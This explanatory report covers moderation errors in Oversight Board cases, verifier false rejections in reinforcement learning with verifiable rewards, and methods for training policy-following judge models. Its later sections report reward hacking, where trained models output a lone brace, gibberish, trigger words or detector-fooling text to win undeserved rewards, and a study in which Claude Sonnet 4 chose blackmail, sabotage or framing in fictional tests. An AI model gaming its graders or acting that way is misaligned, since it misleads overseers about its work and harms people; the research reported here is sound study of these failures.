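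On 16 June 2026, the Oversight Board overturned five more removals in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). In a Greek podcast clip, a drag queen used a slur to describe their own walk and clothes. A Turkish speaker in Berlin joked about shocking other Turks there. An Ecuadorian greeted a friend as "my cholo", a word that people have used to demean Indigenous and mixed-race Ecuadorians but often use affectionately. An American video showed a rap battle in which a Black rapper used the n-word and a white rapper answered with "cracker".

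The Indian case is especially difficult for a word list. A Hindi video told the story of Udaiya Chamar, who fought British rule in the 19th century. A historian can't name him without using the word "Chamar", which is the name of a Dalit community. Many Dalits now use the word with pride, but people also use it as a caste insult.

Only one of the five posts was mainly in English. The audit by Chance and Chang covered only English, so it can't show whether systems do even worse in Greek, Turkish, Spanish or Hindi. The Board's cases can't show this either, because all five are summary decisions, which the Board reserves for cases in which Meta has already admitted its mistake. A success rate of 100% is therefore guaranteed.

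Meta now lets people who appeal a removal explain what they meant by their post. In February 2024, it received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and about 80% of the users who appealed added context, according to the Oversight Board. A fifth of those who did, over a million people, said they wanted to raise awareness, and a third said they were joking. Some were surely making excuses, but the option gives reviewers information they can't get from the post. It is also more practical than having a model treat every author as a member of the community.

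### Graphic images that document a crime

The rule against graphic violence protects viewers from shocking images, but journalists and witnesses use the same images as evidence. Meta removes the most graphic videos by default, under a policy it confirmed in 2023. It can allow them with a warning when there is additional context, but only if someone escalates the case to its specialists.

The Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) covers four posts from Mexico, Ukraine and Brazil that Meta restored. One, from a news organisation, described how a Ukrainian soldier crawled for five days to safety after captors cut his throat. Another, from a teacher, showed students how to care for damaged skin.

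Meta's reasons for restoring the posts were surprisingly literal. It allowed one video from a gas explosion in Mexico City because the burns showed no blistering or weeping fluid, and another because the picture darkened when the camera reached the victims. It allowed the Ukrainian report behind a warning because the image of the wound was a still, and the teacher's video because it showed only surface flesh. None of these reasons concerned the purpose of the posts, so the first Mexico City video might have stayed down if the burns had blistered, even though its educational purpose would have been the same.

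Meta did consider purpose when it reviewed two videos of dead and badly injured people from Tehran and Mashhad. It restored both, partly because their captions showed that they were meant to raise awareness. Iranian security forces had killed protesters in January 2026, and the government had cut off internet access. The person who posted the Mashhad video wanted to help families find their relatives' bodies. The Oversight Board points out in *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) that much of the value of such footage lies in the first hours and days. Families lose that value when a correct decision comes months later.

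Human reviewers can be just as literal when their instructions require it. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls On Meta To Protect Content On Women's Safety* concerns two videos in which women filmed men harassing them on buses in India and Brazil. Meta acknowledged in its public policy that survivors need to share their experiences. But under its internal guidance on secretly filmed sexual images, certain videos of men masturbating in public counted as violations even if the person posting them meant to condemn the act. The Board found that this guidance required reviewers in the Brazilian case to remove the video.

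### Two historical documents

Old material can break a modern rule through no fault of the person who posts it. A 1972 Associated Press photograph shows a naked nine-year-old girl, Phan Thi Kim Phuc, fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted it on Facebook as one of several photographs that had changed the history of war. Facebook removed it under its nudity rules and suspended his account. It also removed copies that the newspaper *Aftenposten* and Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, had posted in protest. Facebook first argued that it was hard to allow a photograph of a naked child in one case and not in others. On 9 September it agreed to let people share the picture, citing its historical importance.

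An image bank is a good way to carry out that decision. Once someone has listed the photograph as permitted, software can recognise every copy and leave it up. The same method spread the error about the Colombian cartoon, and it can spread a correction just as fast. But it only helps with pictures that are already famous, not with an unknown photograph of a recent bombing.

In the days before 4 July 2018, the *Liberty County Vindicator*, a small newspaper in Texas, posted the American Declaration of Independence on Facebook in instalments. Facebook removed the tenth as hate speech. The newspaper suspected that a filter had reacted to the phrase "merciless Indian Savages". Facebook restored the post about a day later and apologised for the mistake.

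The men who signed the Declaration in 1776 meant the phrase as an insult, so it isn't a reclaimed slur. The post was acceptable because of the newspaper's reason for printing it. A rule that protected only friendly uses of offensive words would still remove the Declaration and many other historical documents. Both cases ended quickly because they attracted national attention, which a teacher who posts an obscure colonial letter can't count on.

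### The case for strict rules

Meta lets reviewers consider what a person meant only when the intent is clear from the post itself. In an earlier case, *Violence Against Women*, it told the Oversight Board that guessing at intent invites "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". This is a serious argument, because thousands of reviewers would guess differently and would probably be more generous to groups they know. In its decision on the Argentine poem, the Board objected that Meta's internal guidance prevents reviewers from using the context they would need to see intent.

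Meta's overall error rate is also low as a share of everything people post. In the third quarter of 2025, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of that content, a much smaller share than any reference checker's false rejection rate in Badalova and Mayr's test. But about one in ten of the posts it removed was a false rejection.

The reviewer in the earlier example corrects 80% of mistakes but wrongly reverses 8% of correct decisions. If that reviewer rechecked all of Meta's removals, errors would fall only from 100 to 92 per 1,000. The same reviewer would be very useful for a banked image that users keep appealing successfully, or for reclaimed slurs if the systems are as poor at recognising them as the audit suggests. A company can't identify these cases from averages across all rules and languages.

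Lenient moderation also harms people. Meta defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", and people insulted with them may stop taking part in a discussion. Abuse doesn't always contain a banned word. The Oversight Board describes a Polish case in which a post showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's systems failed to detect the encouragement to suicide, and the Board overturned the company's original decision to leave the post up.

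In 2025 the Board also made Meta remove posts with racist slurs that the company had allowed, according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes 2026 orders to take down a faked video of a British politician that contained hate speech against refugees, and an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman.

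An exception for good purposes also gives people an incentive to fake those purposes. In the harassment cases, the Oversight Board noted concerns that some accounts claim to raise awareness in order to attract attention and earn money. Graphic footage can humiliate the dead and distress people who come across it without warning, whatever the motive for posting it.

A platform can sometimes restrict a post instead of removing it or leaving it untouched. A warning screen and an age limit protect most viewers while keeping the evidence available, so an error in either direction does less harm. Meta used both for the videos from Iran. In the harassment cases, however, it also stopped recommending the posts to other users. The Board objected that this kept the posts from the lawmakers and other people they were meant to reach.

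Meta is replacing much of this process with newer AI models. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the models cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and can account for slang, regional code words and small subcultures. In early tests, they found more than twice as many sexual solicitations as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Models like these could reduce false rejections and false acceptances at once, which changing a threshold can't do.

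The Board's co-chairs welcomed the plan but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. The results Meta gave in March concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, so they don't show how well the new models recognise a reclaimed slur or a video posted as evidence. In September 2024, the Board had also asked for accuracy figures on hate speech comparable across languages or regions, but Meta had not shared them by June 2026.

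## Training experiments with graders that miss equivalent answers

Developers now use automatic checkers to train language models, and the models can learn a checker's mistakes, much as Meta's classifiers may have learned from wrongly removed posts about Öcalan. Most experiments on this use mathematics problems, where researchers can determine whether a rejected answer was right.

### How a checker trains a model

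A language model often solves a hard problem on some attempts and fails on others. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer needs only a verifier and a set of problems with reference answers. The developer then repeats four steps.

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight.
2. The verifier extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the reference answer.
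3. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

A popular method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, calculates how far each solution is above or below its group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

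In an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a problem asked for an acute angle. The reference answer was π/4 and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle in different units. A rule-based verifier, which compares answers using hand-written rules, rejected the model's answer.

Suppose one of eight solutions ends in π/4, two end in 45° and five end in wrong angles. Only the first earns a reward, so its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. Training then discourages the two solutions that ended in 45° as much as the five wrong ones. If no solution had ended in π/4, all eight would have earned 0 and every advantage would have been zero, so the model would have learned nothing from the problem even though two of its solutions were correct.

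### Counting the errors

Both of a verifier's error rates are conditional probabilities:

false rejection rate = P(rejected | correct)

false acceptance rate = P(accepted | incorrect)

Papers on training use other terms, which translate as follows.

| Term in the papers | Meaning |
|---|---|
| False negative rate | False rejection rate |
| Recall, or true positive rate | 1 − false rejection rate |
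| False positive rate | False acceptance rate |
| Precision | P(correct \| accepted) |

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Two other language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 themselves and found only one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it doesn't measure how often the verifier rejects a correct answer.

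This figure is the share of rejected answers that were correct, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The false rejection rate must have been much lower. If the verifier accepted the rest of the roughly one million answers, and all of those were correct, the rate was about 10%.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as writing an interval instead of an inequality.

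Language models used as verifiers tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a comparison on 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based verifier had a false rejection rate of 10.4% and no false acceptances, while a language model had a false rejection rate of 16.2% and a false acceptance rate of 33.6%.

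### Answers that are equivalent by construction

To find false rejections, Xu and colleagues had to rely on other models' opinions of the rejected answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by starting with the reference answer and rewriting it in ways that can't change its value, such as adding a full stop or a line break. A verifier that rejects the result has provably made a false rejection, and nobody needs to judge the case. (Weng and colleagues needed three people to certify their rewritten policies.)

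Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. Some changes deliberately made the answer wrong, to test for false acceptances. The table shows how often each verifier accepted the changed answers that were still equivalent to the originals.

| Verifier | Accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |
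| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX, the standard code for formulas | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| A program that compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| A text-matching program descended from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |

Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, which accepted the code for ½ but rejected the same code followed by a full stop. Earlier reports had blamed such failures on the difficulty of reading mathematical notation. Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the answers, so two developers could use the same software and reward quite different answers without noticing.

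The program in the third row failed to accept correct answers only when it crashed, but if a training program gives no reward after a crash, the effect on the model is the same as a wrong rejection. The program also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a difference of one part in 10,000. If the reference answer was 10,000, for example, it accepted 10,001. It accepted answers that were too high by one for every reference answer of 10,000 or more and for none below.

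The audit added stray line breaks more often than models do, so these percentages aren't false rejection rates for the answers that models write. Huang and colleagues tested Math-Verify on answers from a reasoning model, and it accepted 88% to 95% of the correct ones, depending on the problem set. Xin also scored each verifier only on the forms it is meant to handle, which required some judgment, so the four figures don't cover exactly the same answers. Xin made up 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms. Without them, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%.

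### Two correct forms with unequal rewards

Suppose a model gives only correct answers, half of them in form A and half in form B. The verifier always accepts A but accepts B 54% of the time, about the lowest rate in the audit. The expected rewards are

form A: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

form B: 0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 0 = 0.54

The average reward is 0.77 and the standard deviation is √(0.77 × 0.23), or about 0.42. In a large group of answers, those in form A have an advantage of about +0.55, and those in form B have an average advantage of about −0.55. Training therefore makes form B less common, even though every answer in that form was correct.

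In a simple model of selection, each round multiplies each form's share by its expected reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Share of form A | Share of form B | Average reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.77 | 100% |
| 1 | 64.9% | 35.1% | 0.84 | 100% |
| 3 | 86.4% | 13.6% | 0.94 | 100% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 4.4% | 0.98 | 100% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.00 | 100% |

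A developer who watched only the average reward would see it rise from 0.77 to 1.00 and might conclude that the model was getting better at mathematics. In fact it has only stopped using form B. (Real training takes many smaller steps, and a rule-based verifier usually accepts a particular form either always or never. A form that it never accepts would disappear faster.)

So far the model has lost variety but no accuracy. Now suppose form B is an exact fraction, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and form A is a decimal, which it gets right 60% of the time because it often rounds wrongly. If the verifier rejects all wrong answers, A has an expected reward of 0.60 and B has 0.90 × 0.54, or about 0.49. Training still favours A, so the model's accuracy falls from 75% towards 60%.

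In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier that rejected any answer containing the LaTeX code for a displayed formula. The models stopped using the code and eventually did about as well as they would have with an accurate verifier.

The researchers then made the verifier reject every answer written in English. Qwen, a Chinese company's model, learned to answer in Chinese. The other model, OLMo, learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both still learned to do the sums, but more slowly.

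### How much harm false rejections do

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict from theory that random errors mainly affect how fast a model learns. What matters most in their analysis is

J = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate

When J is above zero, the verifier rewards correct answers more often than wrong ones, and the model should eventually become as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, it gets worse. The verifier in the first example rejects 23% of correct answers at the start. If it accepts no wrong ones, J is 0.77, well above zero. J indicates only whether the model will learn to answer correctly, not which correct form it will use.

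The theory also predicts that the correct approach that is most common at the start will displace the others, even if the verifier treats them all equally. An approach that disappears during training was therefore not necessarily rejected by the verifier.

Some experiments support the optimistic view. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and reversed every test result for randomly chosen groups of solutions. Reversing the results for up to 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, although the results at 20% are also compatible with a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing them for 30% lowered the score by about two points.

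The loss was small because the reversed results only partly cancelled the correct signal. When a share p of the groups have their results reversed, 1 − 2p of the signal remains on average. At 20%, that leaves 60% of the signal, which still favours the better programs. The researchers also redrew the errors each time a problem was used, so no correct form was consistently rejected. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a verifier that always rejects 45°.

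Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion by studying a different kind of error. When they replaced the reference answers with wrong ones, the trained model did 8–10% worse on mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers. Earlier researchers had reported almost no loss from data that was supposedly 100% wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that the data included correct answers. False rejections had distorted this earlier research. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the "wrong" answers in one such set were right, partly because the sorting software had missed equivalent forms.

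Gupta and Joshi argue that accounting for the type of error reconciles most of these results. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can lower the final score if training stops early or limits how far the model can change. Wrong reference answers do more damage. False rejections usually remove useful feedback without rewarding anything wrong, so a model can often still learn despite them.

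Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, training can't improve the model in that subject. A verifier that required a DOI for every reference would cause the same problem whenever the best source was a 1930s book without one, because it would accept no form of the correct citation. The model might learn to cite a worse source that has a DOI, or to attach an unrelated DOI to the book. Nobody seems to have tested this.

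### Giving rejected answers another look

Rule-based verifiers rarely accept a wrong answer, so an obvious remedy is to have a language model recheck only the answers they reject.

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 examples to judge whether a rejected answer was correct. For 50% of problems early in training, the rule-based verifier rejected all eight answers from the model being graded. Larger language models rejected all eight for only 35%, so the graded model had solved the other 15% without getting any reward.

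With TinyV, training took about 6% longer. The table shows the final scores of two models, each trained with and without it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
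| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

For the first model, nearly all of the average gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. The researchers also trained both models on problems where false rejections were known to occur, so training on an ordinary mixture of problems would probably produce a smaller gain. However, the comparison may understate the benefit on the other three tests, because the researchers graded those with the same rule-based verifier. A model that had learned to give correct answers in unusual forms would have lost marks for them.

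Huang and colleagues compared several such combinations. On Skywork-OR1, a difficult collection of mathematics problems, a model-based verifier raised the share of correct answers accepted from 84% to 92%, halving the false rejection rate. They then trained a model on a different collection with a hybrid verifier, in which a small general-purpose language model rechecked answers that the rules had rejected. The trained model averaged 57.3 on six tests, compared with 55.0 when they used rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

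*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization), which combines a rule-based verifier with a reward model that scores how good a solution looks. HERO gives rejected answers partial credit instead of judging them right or wrong a second time. Neither the verifier nor the reward model was good enough alone on problems with hard-to-check answers. Three rule-based verifiers accepted between 10.1% and 68.4% of the correct answers. The reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

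HERO sorts a group of solutions by the verifier's verdict, then rescales the reward model's scores within each part so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If s is the rescaled score, the reward is

rejected answers: −α + 2αs

accepted answers: 1 − β + 2βs

With α and β both set to 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A correct answer in an unexpected form still earns far less than an accepted one. But when the verifier rejects every solution in a group, the reward model's scores still distinguish them. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, these small differences can produce advantages as large as those from rewards of 0 and 1. The model can then learn from problems that would otherwise provide no training signal, as long as the reward model ranks the solutions well. HERO also gives more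 weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

The results for one model on two tests with hard-to-check answers were as follows.

| Training problems | Rules only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row, but its lead over rules alone was 9.2 points after training on easy-to-check problems and 2.3 after training on hard-to-check ones. If its main benefit were crediting correct answers that the rules had missed, its lead should have been larger after training on hard-to-check problems. Much of the improvement probably comes simply from having graded scores.

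### When a model exploits a lenient verifier

Huang and colleagues also tried to improve the language model in their hybrid verifier by training it on examples of correct and incorrect answers. On a fixed set of answers, the trained model recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

When the researchers used this verifier to train another model, rewards suddenly rose after about 450 steps, but the answers were getting worse according to GPT-4o, which they used as an independent judge. The model had learned to give a single opening brace or a long run of gibberish in place of an answer, and the verifier accepted it. The model's best average score was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from rules alone. On Skywork-OR1, the score was 55.5 with the same verifier and 58.7 with rules alone.

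The researchers then tested 13 kinds of trick on a range of verifiers. The verifier they had trained accepted answers that were just an empty symbol, such as a brace, 29.5% of the time. The version without extra training accepted them 23.6% of the time, yet no model had exploited that version during training. The researchers suspect that the model they were training wasn't capable enough to find the weakness. If so, a verifier that seems safe could fail when used to train a stronger model.

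The verifier xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted only 0.2% of the empty symbols. When the researchers trained a model with it, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgment. Written reasoning may make a verifier easier to fool because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning before the verdict.

Models don't always learn to exploit a grader that accepts wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined software tests that passed some faulty programs. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of such programs didn't grow during training, so the model apparently didn't learn to write bugs that the tests would miss. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised rewards by 8.37 points while accuracy on separate problems hardly changed.

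Egashira and colleagues planted false acceptances in their arithmetic verifier to find out what makes the difference. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its solutions with that word but still did mostly sound arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "python", the model wrote imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. A false acceptance does most damage when the model can easily trigger it and doing so interferes with correct work.

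The verifier's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much it harms training. In another version, the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and accuracy levelled off. When the researchers made it accept near misses in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to aim consistently too high or too low. Using an accurate verifier at every tenth step mostly repaired the damage where accuracy had levelled off, but the researchers had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse.

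### Equivalence outside mathematics

Xin could prove that a verifier was wrong to reject ½ followed by a full stop, because the full stop doesn't change the value. But even in mathematics, whether two answers are equivalent sometimes depends on the question. For example, 12/36 equals 1/3, but it is a wrong answer to a problem that asks for the simplest form.

Nobody can prove in this way that ten years of rent payments are equivalent to ten years of loan repayments. A lender has to judge how well one substitutes for the other as evidence. A Stephanus number is closer to the mathematical case, but whether readers can trace a passage easily enough with it still depends on who they are and which books they have. Researchers therefore can't create equivalent social evidence by rewriting an example, and have to collect people's judgments instead. People may disagree, as the annotators did about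 reclaimed slurs.

Another difference is the risk of fraud. A verifier that converts degrees to radians can reject fewer correct answers without accepting any more wrong ones, because the model still has to find the right angle. But if a lender starts to accept letters from landlords, dishonest applicants can forge them.

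## Training models to judge by what a rule is for

Developers have at least four ways to train a language model judge to look past the usual marker of compliance. They can show it paired examples, teach it to reason from a written policy, teach it the reasons behind rules, or make its verdicts consistent across many rules. Researchers have tested all four, but on different tasks and with different measures, so nobody can rank them by their scores. None of the experiments used older forms of compliance.

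### Pairs that differ in one respect

An ordinary training set consists of separate items, each labeled as compliant or not. The items differ in many ways, so a model can learn the wrong difference. If nearly all the compliant references have a DOI and most of the others don't, the model will probably learn to look for a DOI. Two items that differ in only one respect make it clearer what the label depends on.

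In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) made such pairs for six criteria, including correctness and hallucination. For each labelled answer, a language model wrote another answer to the same question that should receive the opposite label. A second model compared the two answers in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if that model picked the right answer both times. They then trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B, a small model, for each criterion, using both the single answers and the pairs.

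The average F1 score across the criteria was 90.4, compared with 87.9 after training on only single answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had no training on these tasks, scored 78.6. But each version of Qwen3-8B was tested on the criterion it had learned, so the results don't show how well it would apply a new one.

These pairs keep the question the same and change whether the answer complies. A judge of old and new references also needs pairs in which the form changes and the verdict doesn't. *reWordBench* (2025) describes this approach for reward models. The researchers paraphrased each answer and trained the model to minimise the average of

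(score of original − target score)² + α(score of original − score of paraphrase)²

The number α sets how heavily training penalises a gap between the two scores. Suppose someone adapts the method to references, with a target score of 1. The model scores a reference 0.9 when it gives the article's DOI and 0.3 when it gives the same article's journal, volume and page. The first term, the squared error of the DOI score, is 0.01. The second term, α times the squared gap between the scores, is 0.36α, so training pushes the two scores together.

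Models trained on paraphrases also performed better on other kinds of change that weren't in their training. This is encouraging, but recognising the Plato reference takes outside knowledge, whereas a reader can see from the words that a paraphrase means roughly the same as the original.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines pairs of answers that differ in one important quality with pairs labelled as ties. To create a tie, the researchers attached two answers to an unrelated question, which made both useless. A model that had learned to favour bullet points would learn that they don't help an irrelevant answer.

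### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models to reason about its safety policies. Earlier methods used such policies to label examples but did not give the model the text. OpenAI instead put the relevant policy in the prompt, had a model write out its reasoning and an answer, and then deleted the policy from the prompt. Training on the results taught the model to recall the policy when it was not in the prompt. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, with rewards from another model that had access to the policy.

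The resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o and other models of the time at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But o1 differed from those models in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from this training.

A model that has memorised a policy needs more training when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable classifiers that avoid this by reading the policy along with each item. They follow the design of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' verdicts. A journal that used such a classifier could amend its policy to accept Stephanus numbers, and the change would take effect the same day.

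OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the classifiers had to label each item correctly under several policies at once. The larger classifier did so for 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were five and errors were independent, accuracy on each policy would be about 86%, compared with 80% for the original model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning about every item on a platform takes a lot of computing power.

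A model can also be given a policy and make little use of it. In *LPG* (2026), researchers took items that broke a policy and deleted only the rules each item broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for this work, did so only 36% of the time. A model that makes this mistake might keep rejecting references without a DOI after a journal had dropped the requirement.

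Experiments with unfamiliar policies and tests give mixed results. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding written policies to the training data raised a small model's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test from the same domain, but barely changed its scores on two other tests. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes image classifiers trained on one of five policy levels. After ordinary training on examples from one extreme level, a classifier labelled every image safe and scored 0% on the other four. Reinforcement learning on the same data generalised better.

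Detailed policies remain hard even for large models. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests models on policies with about 20 rules each. GPT-5.5, the best of the models tested, identified exactly which rules were broken in 54.0% of cases at the first of three levels, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

### Learning the reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prefers to explain its rules to them. It writes in *Claude’s new constitution* that its earlier guidance was a list of separate principles. The company now thinks models need to understand the reasons behind its rules to handle new situations well.

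In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics. They argue that if Claude had to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. Applying one rule literally could then affect how the model behaves in other situations.

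Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without reasons in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional situations in which it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model avoiding such actions in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

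The researchers then tried examples in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. These examples were less like the test but matched the best earlier result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. That result depended on Claude rewriting each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Without the rewrites, the rate was 19%. Rewriting may have improved more than the reasons, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons.

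To apply this method to references, a developer could replace the label "complies" with an explanation of how readers use Stephanus numbers. Such explanations might help a judge with a similar numbering system that wasn't in its training data. But Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a model would do something harmful, which is different from testing whether it can recognise an unusual form of compliance.

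### One rule at a time or all at once

A journal usually has many rules, and a judge model's verdict can depend on how many of them it is given. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidance for its models. In one example, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and a chatbot replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was given all the rules.

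The researchers tested six judges on 500 conversations. They assumed that breaking any rule breaks the whole set, and counted how often a judge's verdict on the set contradicted its verdicts on the separate rules. With two rules, the verdicts conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations. With all 57, they conflicted in 40–80%, almost always because the judge was more lenient when judging the whole set. Making the judges go through the rules one by one reduced contradictions for three judges and increased them for two.

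Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma-4-31B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict on a whole set of rules agreed with the verdicts it had given on each rule separately before training. On new conversations, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules.

A model can judge consistently and still be wrong. If it rejects the Plato reference when it sees the DOI rule alone, this training teaches it to reject the reference under the full policy too. Small errors also add up over many rules. If a judge wrongly finds a violation 1% of the time for each of 57 rules, and the errors are independent, it would reject about 44% of items that comply with every rule. Some of the leniency that the training removed may therefore have been correct.

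Some evidence favours checking requirements separately. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' verdicts with people's. On records of AI coding work, every judge tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more, when it had to check four or five requirements at once. On research reports, the changes were small and mixed.

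Liao and colleagues also improved consistency without training the judge, by having a language model revise the rules. The two best revisions added exemptions and stated which rules take priority. They made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations newly consistent, and 4.0% newly inconsistent. A journal could likewise state in its DOI rule that older books are exempt, instead of leaving the judge to infer this from another page.

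### Judges that add or drop requirements

A judge with more room to interpret a rule can err in both directions. Peng and colleagues collected 2,458 cases in which people had decided whether a piece of AI work met a requirement. The leading models matched the human decisions in most cases, but two errors were common. They accepted work that met only part of the requirement (a false acceptance), or rejected work for failing a condition they had added, such as particular wording (a false rejection).

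The same model could be strict on one task and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required when it judged coding work, but accepted partial reasoning in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps in coding work, but was strict about facts and formatting in reports.

An instruction to be flexible doesn't specify which differences matter. When Peng and colleagues told six judges to accept equivalent wording, five became less accurate on coding work, by 2.5 to 8.1 points, and four became slightly less accurate on research reports. These tests used only a fifth of the cases, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the results fit those from content moderation, where adding definitions to the prompt helped some models and hurt others.

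### A dataset for traceable references

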